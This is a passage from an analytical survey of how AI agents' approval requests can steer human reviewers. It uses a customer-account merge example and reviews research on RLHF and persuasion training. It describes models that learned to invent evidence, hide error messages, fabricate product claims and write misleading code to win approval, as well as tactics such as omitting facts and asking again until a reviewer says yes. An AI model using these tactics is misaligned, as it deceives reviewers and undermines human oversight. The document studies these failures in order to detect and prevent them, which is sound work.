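*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies this model to an AI that wants a person to answer yes to as many questions as possible. If the questions are unrelated, the AI's best reporting rule leaves the person no more accurate than they would be without it, as in the merge example. Related questions can leave the person better off, because the AI's report on one may reveal the answer to another. Even then, the AI's reports never prevent more than half of the mistakes the person would otherwise make.

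### How the reviewer's threshold affects steering

The assistant gains because the reviewer's answer jumps from no to yes at 50%. A merge that is certainly good and one that is 50% likely to be good both get a yes, so the assistant can mix bad merges in with the good ones until the reviewer is only just willing to approve. The most approvals it can get this way is

number of good proposals / reviewer's threshold.

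| Reviewer approves if the chance of a good merge is at least | Most approvals out of 100 | Bad merges approved |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75 | 45 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |

A reviewer should require more confidence before approving when wrong approvals do more harm. If a wrong merge is three times as bad as a wrong refusal, the reviewer should approve only when the merge is more than 75% likely to be right. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver who commits to refusing whenever any doubt remains can force the sender to disclose everything.

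That works only if the assistant can't make up evidence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play a prosecutor and rewarded it for persuading a simulated juror. By the end of training, it used false information in 73% of games with a neutral juror and in nearly all games with a juror who started out doubtful.

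Anything that lowers the reviewer's threshold for approval makes steering easier. AI recommendations lowered this threshold in Benk and Miller's word puzzles. With a threshold of 30%, the reviewer in the merge example would approve everything without any information.

Reviewers would often approve a programming agent's command even if the permission prompt told them nothing about it. Suppose 99% of commands are harmless, and the reviewer approves anything at least 90% likely to be harmless. The reviewer will then approve every command if the prompts reveal nothing. More informative prompts can't raise the number of approvals and may lower it, so training a model on approvals would give it an incentive to reveal as little as possible.

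In the merge example, the incentive to steer disappears if the reviewer gives a probability instead of a yes or no. With full disclosure, 30 merges score 100% and the rest score zero. With the steering report, 60 merges score 50% and the rest score zero. The total is the same, so the assistant has no incentive to prefer either report. This holds only if the reviewer knows the assistant's reporting rule.

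### What a yes is worth

Comparing the risk of harm before and after a reviewer's approval shows how informative that approval is. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 actions, 100 of which (1%) are harmful.

| | Inattentive reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions approved | 9,603 of 9,900 (97%) | 8,910 of 9,900 (90%) |
| Harmful actions approved | 86 of 100 (86%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
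| Share of approved actions that are harmful | 0.89% | 0.22% |
| Share of refused actions that are harmful | 4.5% | 7.5% |

The inattentive reviewer's two approval rates match Anthropic's figures for Claude Code users and for its paid testers. Those are different groups, so the figures can't be combined into an estimate of the real risk.

The inattentive reviewer's approval reduces the risk only from 1% to 0.89%. The careful reviewer's approval reduces it by more than three-quarters, but this reviewer also refuses 693 more harmless actions while stopping 66 more harmful ones, or about ten needless refusals for each extra harm prevented. That is worthwhile if the harm is a deleted customer database, but probably not if it is a misnamed file.

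The same calculation works for any starting risk:

odds of harm after a yes = odds before × (share of harmful actions approved / share of harmless actions approved).

The ratio in parentheses is 0.89 for the inattentive reviewer and 0.22 for the careful one. If a reviewer approves harmful and harmless actions equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so asking the question provides no information about whether the action is harmful.

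A reviewer's approval is no evidence that an action is harmless if the reviewer approves harmful actions just as often. This is true of a reviewer who approves everything, and equally true of one who approves 60% of harmless actions and 60% of harmful ones, although all those refusals would make the review look serious. A leading question that pushes both rates toward 100% also pushes the ratio between them toward 1, so the company collects more approvals, but each is weaker evidence that the action is harmless.

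### Asking until the answer is yes

Repeating a request also makes approval weaker evidence that an action is harmless. The careful reviewer approves a harmful action 20% of the time. If each answer is independent, the chance of five refusals in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An assistant that asks up to five times therefore gets a harmful action approved about 67% of the time.

Asking repeatedly has little effect on how many harmless actions the reviewer approves, because most of them pass the first time. If the assistant asks up to five times about each action, the harmful share of approved actions rises from 0.22% to 0.67%. That undoes more than half the benefit of a careful reviewer.

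The damage comes from counting only the last answer. This reviewer would refuse a harmless action four times in a row only once in 10,000 cases. On these assumptions, an action approved after four refusals has about a 90% chance of being harmful, so an approval log should record every refusal that came before a yes.

Real answers aren't fully independent, because people remember what they said. In every row of the next table, reviewers approve 20% of harmful actions on the first request, but the rows differ in how reviewers respond to being asked again.

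| How reviewers respond to a harmful action | Approved within five requests |
|---|---|
| Each answer is independent | 67% |
| Half never approve, and the rest approve 40% of the time | 46% |
| One in five always approves, and the rest never do | 20% |
| The chance of a yes rises by ten percentage points with each request | 93% |

Repeating the question gains nothing if people have firm views, and gains a great deal if they give way under pressure.

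Answers are most likely to be independent when an assistant takes the same request to five people who don't know about the earlier refusals. The hospital auditors' advice not to take an unanswered question to a different physician guards against this kind of repeated asking.

The starting figure of 20% may also be too low. The lowest approval rate for extra actions in any group in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* was 40%. At that rate, at least one of five independent requests would be approved 92% of the time.

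### Reviewers who don't know the reporting rule

The merge example assumes that the reviewer knows exactly how the assistant decides what passes. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, make a similar assumption about people who talk to AI models. They argue that a company commits its model to one way of responding when it releases the model with fixed weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A reviewer could learn from experience how the model tends to respond, but only by finding out later which approvals were wrong.

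Many reviewers probably know much less than this, which makes steering easier. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, distinguish sophisticated people, who consider why an algorithm showed them certain facts, from naive ones, who take them at face value. A sophisticated reviewer who sees only a matching name and phone number will wonder about the birth dates. If a naive reviewer treats "passes" as proof, the assistant can pass all 100 merges and get 70 bad ones approved.

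Leaving facts out isn't always steering, though. Guo and Spiess also simulated an algorithm that has the same goals as the person and chooses which features of a house to show. Showing ten well-chosen features led to smaller errors than showing all 43. A developer who tries to avoid steering by including every fact in the request could make decisions worse.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, 2019) tested the theory in a laboratory, including a version of the prosecutor example. On average, people responded to the rules in the direction the theory predicts, but not always by the predicted amount. When senders had to follow a reporting rule they had announced, they revealed more if they could only hide facts than if they could also misstate them, although the theory predicts no difference. This result gives some support for making agents quote their evidence,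 as hospital queries must.

A reviewer can also check the merges independently, but training the assistant with such reviewers could cancel the benefit. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the bad merges that the assistant passes. If the assistant doesn't change its rule, the reviewer approves 15 bad merges instead of 30. But the assistant could learn in training to pass 60 bad merges, and the reviewer would then approve 30 of them along with the 30 good ones, the same as without the check. In this example, the check reduces bad approvals after such training only if it catches more than four in seven bad merges, because the assistant then has too few bad merges to make up for those caught. A weaker check still helps if the assistant wasn't trained against it.

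However, training may not find the best steering rule. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) analyzed an adviser that learns by trial and error which messages earn it a reward. The person it advises always knows how it currently chooses its messages and adjusts to that. When their interests conflict, the adviser never settles on a fixed way of communicating, because it keeps exaggerating and the person keeps discounting its messages. In simulations, the messages still conveyed a lot of information, and both sides did better than in the best stable outcome that standard theory predicts when advisers can't commit to a rule.

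That is encouraging, but it depends on a person who adjusts immediately. A real reviewer may take weeks to notice that "passes" has come to mean less, and until then the system can gain approval by exaggerating. The adviser was also a very simple learning program. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) found that language models can learn to persuade more effectively when rewarded for it. Even a small model with about three billion weights did so, although the audience in training was another language model.

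Collina and colleagues suggest competition among AI systems as a protection. In their example, a doctor consults several systems, each of which favors its sponsor's drugs. Because the biases offset one another, the doctor can do as well as with a single unbiased system. This wouldn't help a reviewer whose assistants had all learned to seek approval, since their biases would be in the same direction.

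### Raters who see only part of the work

Besides reviewers' answers, reward can come from raters, the people who compare a model's outputs in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training favors the kind of output they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when raters see less than the model does.

In the paper's main example, an agent tries to install software and fails. It can leave the error message in the log or add a short piece of code that hides it. A rater who sees only the logs may prefer the log without the error, and training then rewards hiding errors. If the rater is suspicious enough of a log that doesn't mention the installation, training no longer rewards hiding the error.

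Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem. In a second example, the installation succeeds, and the log normally doesn't mention it. A rater who takes the missing entry to mean that the agent skipped the job will reward the agent for printing a long, unnecessary record. A rater who is similarly suspicious of confirmation requests could teach an agent to list every check it made, and reviewers would then have to search the list for the two birth dates.

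Lang and colleagues proved that, in their model, if rewarding approval leads to worse behavior than the best available, the agent must be making its work look better than it is, sacrificing real performance to make a good impression, or both. The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call that case unrealistic. A rater who sees the merge request but not the customer accounts can't tell that the assistant left out the birth dates, and may well prefer the shorter, more confident version.

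## Training a model to ask without steering

Training on human approval teaches models to persuade the people who rate them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models with rewards that imitated human raters. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward came either from people's judgments of earlier arguments or from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. The other model wrote programs and earned its reward by passing two very simple tests, because people in a pilot had checked programs in roughly that way.

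Afterward, 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
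|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The passage model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote hard-to-read code that often passed the students' tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

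Wen and colleagues also trained versions that earned a reward only for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less. The problem therefore came mainly from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later found a similar pattern in shopping advice. They trained a chatbot that could see product details hidden from the customer. A larger language model played the customer and judged the advice right after each conversation. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose but their purchases served them worse. In one case, the chatbot said two products had 8K resolution when neither did. People who tried a chatbot trained this way rated it 3.74 out of 5 at first, but 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met their needs.

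### What training for clarifying questions rewards

Several groups train models to ask better questions, but they reward usefulness rather than neutrality. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, scored each of a model's replies by how the rest of the conversation was likely to go. A second model played a user with a known goal and continued the conversation, and then

reward = task success − length penalty + interactivity,

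with another language model judging the interactivity. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

This reward doesn't discourage leading questions. One of the paper's examples of a helpful question is "Should I maintain an engaging tone in the conclusion like the introduction?" The question suggests an answer and assumes that the introduction is engaging. That does little harm in an essay, but a model that phrases questions this way might also ask, "Should I merge these like the other duplicates?", which assumes that they are duplicates.

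This kind of training may even reward leading questions. A simulated user with a fixed goal can correct a wrong guess, so guessing does little harm and may save a turn. But a real person who hasn't thought about the tone yet may accept whatever the model suggests.

Other projects have similar aims. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for when and what it asks, to improve task success and shorten the dialogue. *When and What to Ask* (2026) scores questions by how much of the missing information they cover, and *Let Me Clarify* (2026) scores them by the accuracy of the final answer. A leading question such as "These are the same customer, right?" could score well on any of these measures if the model's guess is usually correct.

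Training can also teach a model to ask too little. In one run in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or more. It still earned a reward of 0.881, close to a rival method's average of 0.918.

### Rules in the prompt

The easiest way to make a model ask neutral questions is to put rules in its instructions, such as "Show the evidence on both sides." This requires no training data, and a developer can change the rules in minutes.

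Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, tested how much a list of mistakes helps. They used interviews in which software analysts asked people how they choose apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. Without the list, GPT-4o wrote follow-up questions that raters found about as relevant, clear and informative as the analysts' own.

The researchers then listed 14 common mistakes, such as using jargon or asking something too vague. GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote questions meant to avoid a given mistake. Raters thought GPT-4o had avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs.

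GPT-4o did much worse when it had to avoid all 14 mistakes at once. Only one of its 30 questions succeeded, although 28 avoided at least 11. GPT-4o graded the questions itself. Current models would probably do better, but a model given all the hospital query rules in a prompt may still break some of them. Leading questions weren't among the 14 mistakes, and nobody measured whether the questions changed what interviewees said.

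When writing their rules, Shen and colleagues turned each mistake into a positive instruction, such as "consider alternatives," because language models handle negation poorly. They added an example for each of four mistakes that GPT-4o often misjudged.

Rules are least effective when training rewards behavior they prohibit. Wei and colleagues trained small models to persuade a simulated juror and gave the models definitions of 31 acceptable strategies and 11 dishonest or coercive ones. Before training, these definitions reduced the use of the bad strategies by 6% in one model and 14% in another. Once training rewarded the models for changing the juror's mind, they soon went back to the bad strategies, even though their written reasoning identified those strategies as prohibited.

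### Learning from neutral rewrites

A developer could also collect leading requests, have people rewrite each one neutrally, and train the model to produce the rewrites through supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model's output more like the examples it is trained on. This needs perhaps hundreds or thousands of rewritten requests, and nobody seems to have tried it on confirmation requests.

The most closely related experiments are only partly encouraging. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 614 conversations without the bad strategies, which, together with the written definitions, reduced those strategies by 16% to 45%, depending on the model and on who had written the examples. Training the models for persuasion then reversed much of this improvement. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), models trained on synthetic conversations did slightly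 worse at a writing task than the models they started from. One model's score fell from 0.50 to 0.46, while a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.65.

An editor also can't add evidence they haven't seen when rewriting a question. Suppose an editor gets only the text "Duplicate customer found. Merge them to keep your records clean?" The editor might change it to "Should I merge these two accounts?" The new question sounds fair but still omits the customers' birth dates. A model trained on such pairs would learn a neutral tone but keep omitting the facts that matter. Both the editor and the model during training would need to see the account records.

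### A critic that checks each question

A critic is a second model that compares each draft with a rubric, or written list of criteria. It can send a bad draft back for revision or lower the reward during training. The developer needs a rubric and enough expert-labeled questions to check whether the critic applies it correctly.

Shen and colleagues' study shows that a critic can agree with an expert on most judgments and still miss most cases of some kinds of mistake. GPT-4o and the analyst judged whether each of 30 interview questions showed each of the 14 mistakes, and agreed on 81% of the 420 judgments. Chance would have produced about 52%. But the analyst found 17 cases of jargon, overly technical questions or questions unsuited to the interviewee, and GPT-4o flagged only two. The two still agreed at least 80% of the time on those three mistakes, because GPT-4o was usually right to report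 no problem. If leading questions are rare, a critic that never flags one will also agree with the experts most of the time.

Wei and colleagues took 0.3 points off a model's reward for each bad strategy that a judge model found, and the number of bad strategies fell by more than half. Training with the penalty raised the smaller model's persuasiveness by 27%, compared with about 75% without it. This reduced gain isn't a drawback for confirmation requests, which shouldn't be persuasive.

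The same judge model assigned the penalties and measured the improvement, so the trained models may partly have learned what that judge fails to detect. The penalties also worked better on coercion than on distortion. This makes sense, because a judge can spot "I urge you to update your belief" from the text alone but has to check the evidence to spot a distorted fact. So a critic of merge requests would need the account records as well as the question.

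Recognizing a fault doesn't stop a model from committing it. Wei and colleagues trained models to spot their own fabricated claims almost perfectly, but the models still used about as many bad strategies as before. A model that can explain why a question is leading may still ask it if leading questions earn more reward.

### Rewarding correct decisions

Another approach is to reward the model when the reviewer makes the right decision, whether that is yes or no. In a made-up example, the database assistant proposes 100 merges, 60 right and 40 wrong, and tries two ways of asking about each. In the leading version, it writes "Duplicate customer found" and leaves out the birth dates. In the neutral version, it shows both dates, asks how many customers the accounts belong to, and then asks for permission to merge them.

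| | Leading request | Neutral request |
|---|---|---|
| Right merges approved (of 60) | 57 | 51 |
| Wrong merges approved (of 40) | 30 | 8 |
| Score if each approval earns a point | 87 | 59 |
| Score if each correct decision earns a point | 67 | 83 |

The leading request results in 67 correct decisions, made up of 57 approvals of right merges and 10 refusals of wrong ones. Rewarding the assistant for approvals would therefore teach it to hide the birth dates, while rewarding it for correct decisions would teach it to show them. The developer can also compare the requests by the harm they cause. If a wrong merge is three times as bad as a wrong refusal, the leading request causes 93 units of harm and the neutral one causes 33.

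But a correct-decision reward doesn't always favor neutral questions. Suppose the assistant has its own opinion about each pair, which is right 90% of the time, and it words each request to lead toward that opinion. If reviewers go along 95% of the time, they make

90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.05 = 86

correct decisions, three more than with the neutral request. Training would then favor leading the reviewer toward whatever the assistant believes. Reviewers would catch only one in twenty of its mistakes, and the company would do better to let the assistant decide alone, since it would be right 90 times.

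To prevent this, the developer could train on cases in which the assistant's opinion is wrong half the time. Leading the reviewer would then produce only 50 correct decisions out of 100, while the neutral request would still produce about 83 if reviewers judge those pairs as well as the others. Training on these cases would reward the assistant for helping reviewers catch its mistakes, which is the reason for asking them.

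*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest real trial of this kind of training. People read a short social media post and decided whether a person or an AI had written it. A model gave them hints that began "Look for..." and never stated a verdict.

The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained a small predictor of what people would decide after reading a post and hint. They then trained the model to write hints that, according to the predictor, would lead to correct decisions, and compared these hints with others on 1,277 people.

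| Hints that people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| From the untrained model | 51.2% |
| Trained on which hints people preferred | about 54% |
| Trained on the model's own accuracy | about 55% |
| Trained on decisions by a language model playing the reader | 55.2% |
| Trained on people's decisions | 63.8% |

Preference training didn't mislead people here the way it had in Wen and colleagues' study, but it didn't help them much either. People preferred the resulting hints to the original ones 62% of the time. Rewarding the model for its own accuracy helped readers little more, even though the model then answered correctly 86% of the time, so a model can evidently answer correctly and still be bad at helping someone else find the answer.

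With the best hints, people became better at telling the two kinds of post apart, not just more likely to say "AI." Their d′ (discrimination) rose from about 0 to 0.7. The method also worked on a second task, guessing the party of a speaker in Congress, where accuracy was 61.7% with hints and 50.7% without.

Part of this success looks like leading the reader, though. When an AI had written the post, 81% of the best hints drew attention to features that readers associate with AI, such as "neatly balanced emotional contrasts." The figure was below 40% for the other kinds of hint. Shu and colleagues present this as correcting a bias, since the other hints tended to suggest a human author whoever had written the post. That is fair, but the model had also learned to suggest an answer without stating it. When such a model is wrong, its hints will probably mislead people just as indirectly.

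### When the right decision is unknown

A developer can reward correct decisions only when the right decision is known, and often the company doesn't know it. The simplest solution is to build cases with known answers. A developer could copy one customer's record and mistype the birth date, or pair the records of a real father and son. But these cases may be easier than real ones, and a model may learn to recognize them.

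Another solution is to ask for a judgment only after the outcome is known. Liang and colleagues simulated this by showing the model that played the customer whether the purchase met its needs before asking for its judgment. The simulated outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot couldn't improve it by exaggerating.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating right after the conversation | Rating after learning the outcome | Regretted the decision |
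|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Judgments after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

These results come from 200 people who used one of the two chatbots. Ratings right after the conversation were nearly the same for both, so a company that looked only at those wouldn't have known which chatbot served its customers better.

Outcome data comes mainly from the requests that reviewers approve. Buyers in this study learned whether they had chosen well, but people who bought nothing got no further information. Similarly, a company will hear about some of its wrong merges when customers complain, but will seldom hear about good merges that its reviewers refused. It could learn about those by investigating a random sample of refusals.

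Preferences are harder, because no record shows whether someone was right to want express shipping. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the answers used in training aren't real preferences, because people answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful.

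In training like CollabLLM's, the simulated user's preferences are known only because the developer chose them. With real people, a developer could check whether they later change or return what they chose. This is weak evidence of what they prefer, since many people keep a choice they don't like to avoid the trouble of changing it.

### Penalizing answers that depend on what the asker wants

One possible training signal doesn't need the right answer. The developer runs the assistant twice on the same two accounts. In one run, the assistant can finish its task only if the reviewer says there is one customer, and in the other only if the reviewer says there are two. Different reviewers answer each version. If the assistant asks neutrally, its goal shouldn't affect their answers, so the developer subtracts

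penalty = λ × |share answering "one" in the first run − share answering "one" in the second run|,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If 85% say "one" in the first run and 45% in the second, the gap is 40 points.

This would work for preferences as well as facts, but it appears to be only a proposal so far. An assistant could also easily avoid the penalty, since hiding the birth dates in both runs, or asking an uninformative question in both, can produce a gap of zero. For facts, the developer should therefore combine the penalty with a reward for correct decisions. For preferences, a critic could check that the request includes every realistic option.

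Like any split-ballot comparison, this takes a lot of answers, so developers would almost certainly use simulated reviewers. That adds another way to fail, because simulated reviewers may not respond as people do. Given the same original hints, Shu and colleagues' language model playing the reader was right 76% of the time, while people were right 51%. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) likewise found only slight agreement between what models judged would change people's minds and what actually did.

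Even a predictor built from human decisions can fail once a model trains against it. Shu and colleagues' predictor estimated that people would be right 71% of the time with the best hints, but they were right 64% of the time. It didn't overestimate accuracy for any of the other three sets of trained hints that the researchers checked. The model had probably learned some wordings that raised the predictor's score more than they helped people. Updating the predictor with new human answers during training should reduce this problem.

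### A question-writer that doesn't know the preferred answer

Instead of training the assistant to be neutral, a developer could have a second model write the assistant's questions, as in a blind line-up. The second model would see the two account records and the decision the reviewer has to make, but not the assistant's conclusion. This needs no training data, only an extra model call for each request. No published experiment seems to have tested it on confirmation requests.

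The writer should get the original records rather than the assistant's summary. A summary that includes "likely typo in birth date" gives the writer the assistant's conclusion. GPT-4 learned of the adults' suspicions from case notes in the same way when it interviewed simulated children.

Keeping the conclusion from the writer doesn't guarantee that the writer stays neutral. It may guess that an assistant asking about duplicates wants to merge them, or study the records and reach the same conclusion itself. Two copies of one model are especially likely to make the same mistake. The developer could tell the writer to ask how many customers there are without mentioning a merge, and put the request for permission in a separate message. Rewarding the writer when the assistant finishes its task would also be a mistake, since the writer would then have the same incentive to steer as the assistant.

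### Catching what a question leaves out

Omission is the hardest kind of steering to train away, because each sentence in the request can be true and neutrally worded. Examining the model's internal activity may not help yet. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses this activity and had been nearly perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did little better than guessing on their own programming model, which had become misleading without anyone intending it.

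If the assistant had to include everything, reviewers could miss the birth dates. A better check might be to show some reviewers only the request and give others the full records and plenty of time. If both groups make the same decisions, whatever the request left out probably didn't matter. If reviewers approve 87 of 100 merges from the request alone but only 60 from the full records, the request is missing something important.

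The developer could lower the assistant's reward by the share of decisions that differ. This needs no answer key, although the careful reviewers will sometimes be wrong too. This method would be expensive, so a developer might use it on a few hundred requests and use the results to correct a cheaper critic. It also can't catch anything missing from the records, such as a phone call in which the customer mentioned a son with the same name.

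## Testing whether a model's questions steer

A company can test its agent's requests by checking them against written criteria, reversing their wording, planting known errors in the cases, or comparing reviewers' answers with what other people decide from the full evidence. The table shows which faults each test would catch in requests to merge customer accounts.

| Fault | Reading the text | Reversed wording | Planted errors | Full evidence |
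|---|---|---|---|---|
| The title announces "Duplicate customer found" | Yes | Not if both versions keep the title | Yes | Yes |
| The request omits the birth dates | Only with the records at hand | No | Yes, if some errors involve birth dates | Yes |
| Reviewers say yes out of habit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The options leave out something reviewers want | Sometimes | No | No | Yes |

### Reading the requests

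A text audit is the cheapest test. The company collects a few hundred of the agent's requests, along with the records the agent had when it wrote them, and a person or a language model scores each request against a rubric.

The requests should come from real work. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models short scenarios about whether an agent should act or ask first. Every model asked less often when it had to do the task itself than when it judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when doing the task. A model could also word a request differently in the middle of a job than when a tester says, "How would you ask?"

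Research on interviews offers a rubric. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, built an AI interviewer and compared it with a rival system, MimiTalk, in interviews with 70 workers. They define a leading question as one that "introduces new content, embeds presuppositions, or evaluates the interviewee's response." Their rubric has five scores:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests a specific answer, and the reply raises doubt about whether it is the person's own |
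| 2 | Suggests a direction, but the reply shows no sign that the person just went along |
| 3 | Introduces the topic with little added content |
| 4 | Repeats or extends what the person said |
| 5 | Uses only the person's own content or universal concepts |

The top three scores are so similar that they were merged into one, and a language model scored the questions on the resulting three-point scale. SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973, which implies that only about four questions in 100 lost a point. Two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's got the lowest score.

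Nobody checked these scores against human ratings of the same questions. Instead, five experts in qualitative research rated 20 whole transcripts for how well the questions avoided imposing the interviewer's assumptions. SparkMe averaged 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts agreed only moderately with one another. Some remarked that SparkMe's questions could be long, multi-part or "highly framed." The model's nearly identical averages barely reflect these problems.

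The model's lowest scores are also debatable. One went to MimiTalk for "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?", which is a fair question if the worker had just said that none were. Another went to a SparkMe question that Anugraha and colleagues call largely open-ended. The audit is therefore decent evidence that blatantly leading questions were rare, but weak evidence about subtler ones.

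This kind of rating comes from *Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions* (Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey, 2022), and people can apply it consistently. Raters who scored 19 interviews for *Clean Language Interviewing as a second-person method in the Science of Consciousness* (Nehyba and Lawley, 2020) reached substantial agreement. A company could have two people score a few hundred requests and check a model's scores against theirs.

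The rubric needs two changes before it suits confirmation requests. First, it should allow facts with a source and penalize interpretations. An interviewer should add as little content as possible, but an agent often has to tell the reviewer things, such as the two birth dates. Second, raters should score the request alone. The scores depend partly on the reply, and a click on "Yes" doesn't show whether the reviewer simply accepted the agent's suggestion.

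Shen and colleagues' study of interviewer mistakes showed that agreement with human raters isn't enough to establish that a model can do the scoring. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that agreed with human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature. A company can run the same check on its scoring model by giving it each merge request with and without the birth dates. If the score doesn't drop when the dates are removed, the model isn't detecting the omission.

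### Reversing the question

A reversed-wording test works like a split-ballot survey. Reviewers consider the same cases, but a randomly chosen half see "Merge these accounts?" and the other half see "Keep these accounts separate?" If the answers depended only on the accounts, the percentages of yes answers in the two halves would add up to 100%, since everyone who favors merging would say no to keeping the accounts separate.

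Suppose 80% say yes to merging and 55% say yes to keeping the accounts separate. The total is 135%, and the 35 points above 100 measure acquiescence. The same figures also give an estimate of what reviewers think. Let *a* be the percentage who would say yes to either question, *m* the percentage who favor merging, and *s* the percentage who favor separate accounts. Then

a + m = 80,  a + s = 55,  and  a + m + s = 100,

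so a = 35, m = 45 and s = 20. "Merge these accounts?" got 80% approval, although only 45% of reviewers favored merging whichever way the company asked.

If some reviewers would say no to both questions, *a* is larger by the percentage who would, so 35 is a minimum. A "can't tell" button has the same effect, so if 10% press it under both wordings, acquiescence comes to 45 points. The margin of error is about six points either way with 400 reviewers in each group, and about twelve with 100.

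The test can't detect a slant that both versions of the question share. If both leave out the birth dates, 95% of reviewers might say yes when asked whether to merge the accounts, and 5% when asked whether to keep them separate. The total would be the ideal 100%, even though the missing dates had misled nearly everyone.

The two questions also have to be true opposites. In the survey experiments, "forbid" and "not allow" weren't, and "keep separate" may sound safer than "merge" or more like extra work. Trying two or three pairs of wordings would show how much the result depends on the words chosen. If a question isn't yes-or-no, such as "How many customers do these accounts belong to?", the company can swap the order of the answers instead.

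### Planting errors

To measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, the company can use the same kind of constructed cases as in training, such as father-and-son pairs mixed with true duplicates. The error should be in the records before the agent reads them, so that the agent words its request as it would for any merge it believes is correct. The testers work on a copy of the database, so approving a wrong merge does no harm.

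Suppose reviewers see 100 sound proposals and 100 flawed ones under each of two wordings:

| | Leading wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 95 | 90 |
| Flawed proposals approved | 70 | 40 |
| All approvals (of 200) | 165 | 130 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 125 | 150 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.12 | 1.53 |
| Bias, c | −1.08 | −0.51 |

The last two rows use the same formulas for d′ and c as before, in which Z converts a share into a distance along the bell curve. For the leading wording, Z(0.95) is 1.64 and Z(0.70) is 0.52, so

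d′ = 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12  and  c = −½(1.64 + 0.52) = −1.08.

For the neutral wording, Z(0.90) is 1.28 and Z(0.40) is −0.25, so

d′ = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53  and  c = −½(1.28 − 0.25) = −0.51.

The leading wording made reviewers more willing to approve proposals and worse at telling sound ones from flawed ones. If d′ had stayed at 1.53 and reviewers had only become more willing to approve, they would have approved about 54 flawed proposals by the point where they approved 95 sound ones. So about 14 of the 30 extra flawed approvals come from greater willingness to approve, and about 16 from poorer discrimination. The poorer discrimination suggests that the request hid relevant information or distracted reviewers from it.

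A company that looked only at approval rates would pick the leading wording, which had an approval rate of 82.5%, compared with 65% for the other wording. Reviewers could easily be more satisfied with the leading wording too, because a request that omits awkward facts is quicker to read and gives them less to worry about. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered clarifying questions were more satisfied with the assistant's answers even though they checked them less.

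When nearly all proposals are sound, the leading wording can even produce more correct decisions overall, so a negative c isn't always bad. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold when people check AI-assisted work. Counting only the costs of mistakes, it becomes

β = (sound proposals / flawed proposals) × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a wrong approval).

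A reviewer should refuse when what they see is more than β times as likely to come from a flawed proposal as from a sound one. If there are 19 sound proposals for every flawed one, and a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a needless refusal, β is 1 and the ideal c is zero. If a wrong approval is only twice as bad, β is 9.5, and the reviewer should lean heavily toward approving. Before the test, a company should decide how much worse a wrong approval is than a needless refusal. Otherwise it may be tempted to choose a figure that justifies whatever result it gets.

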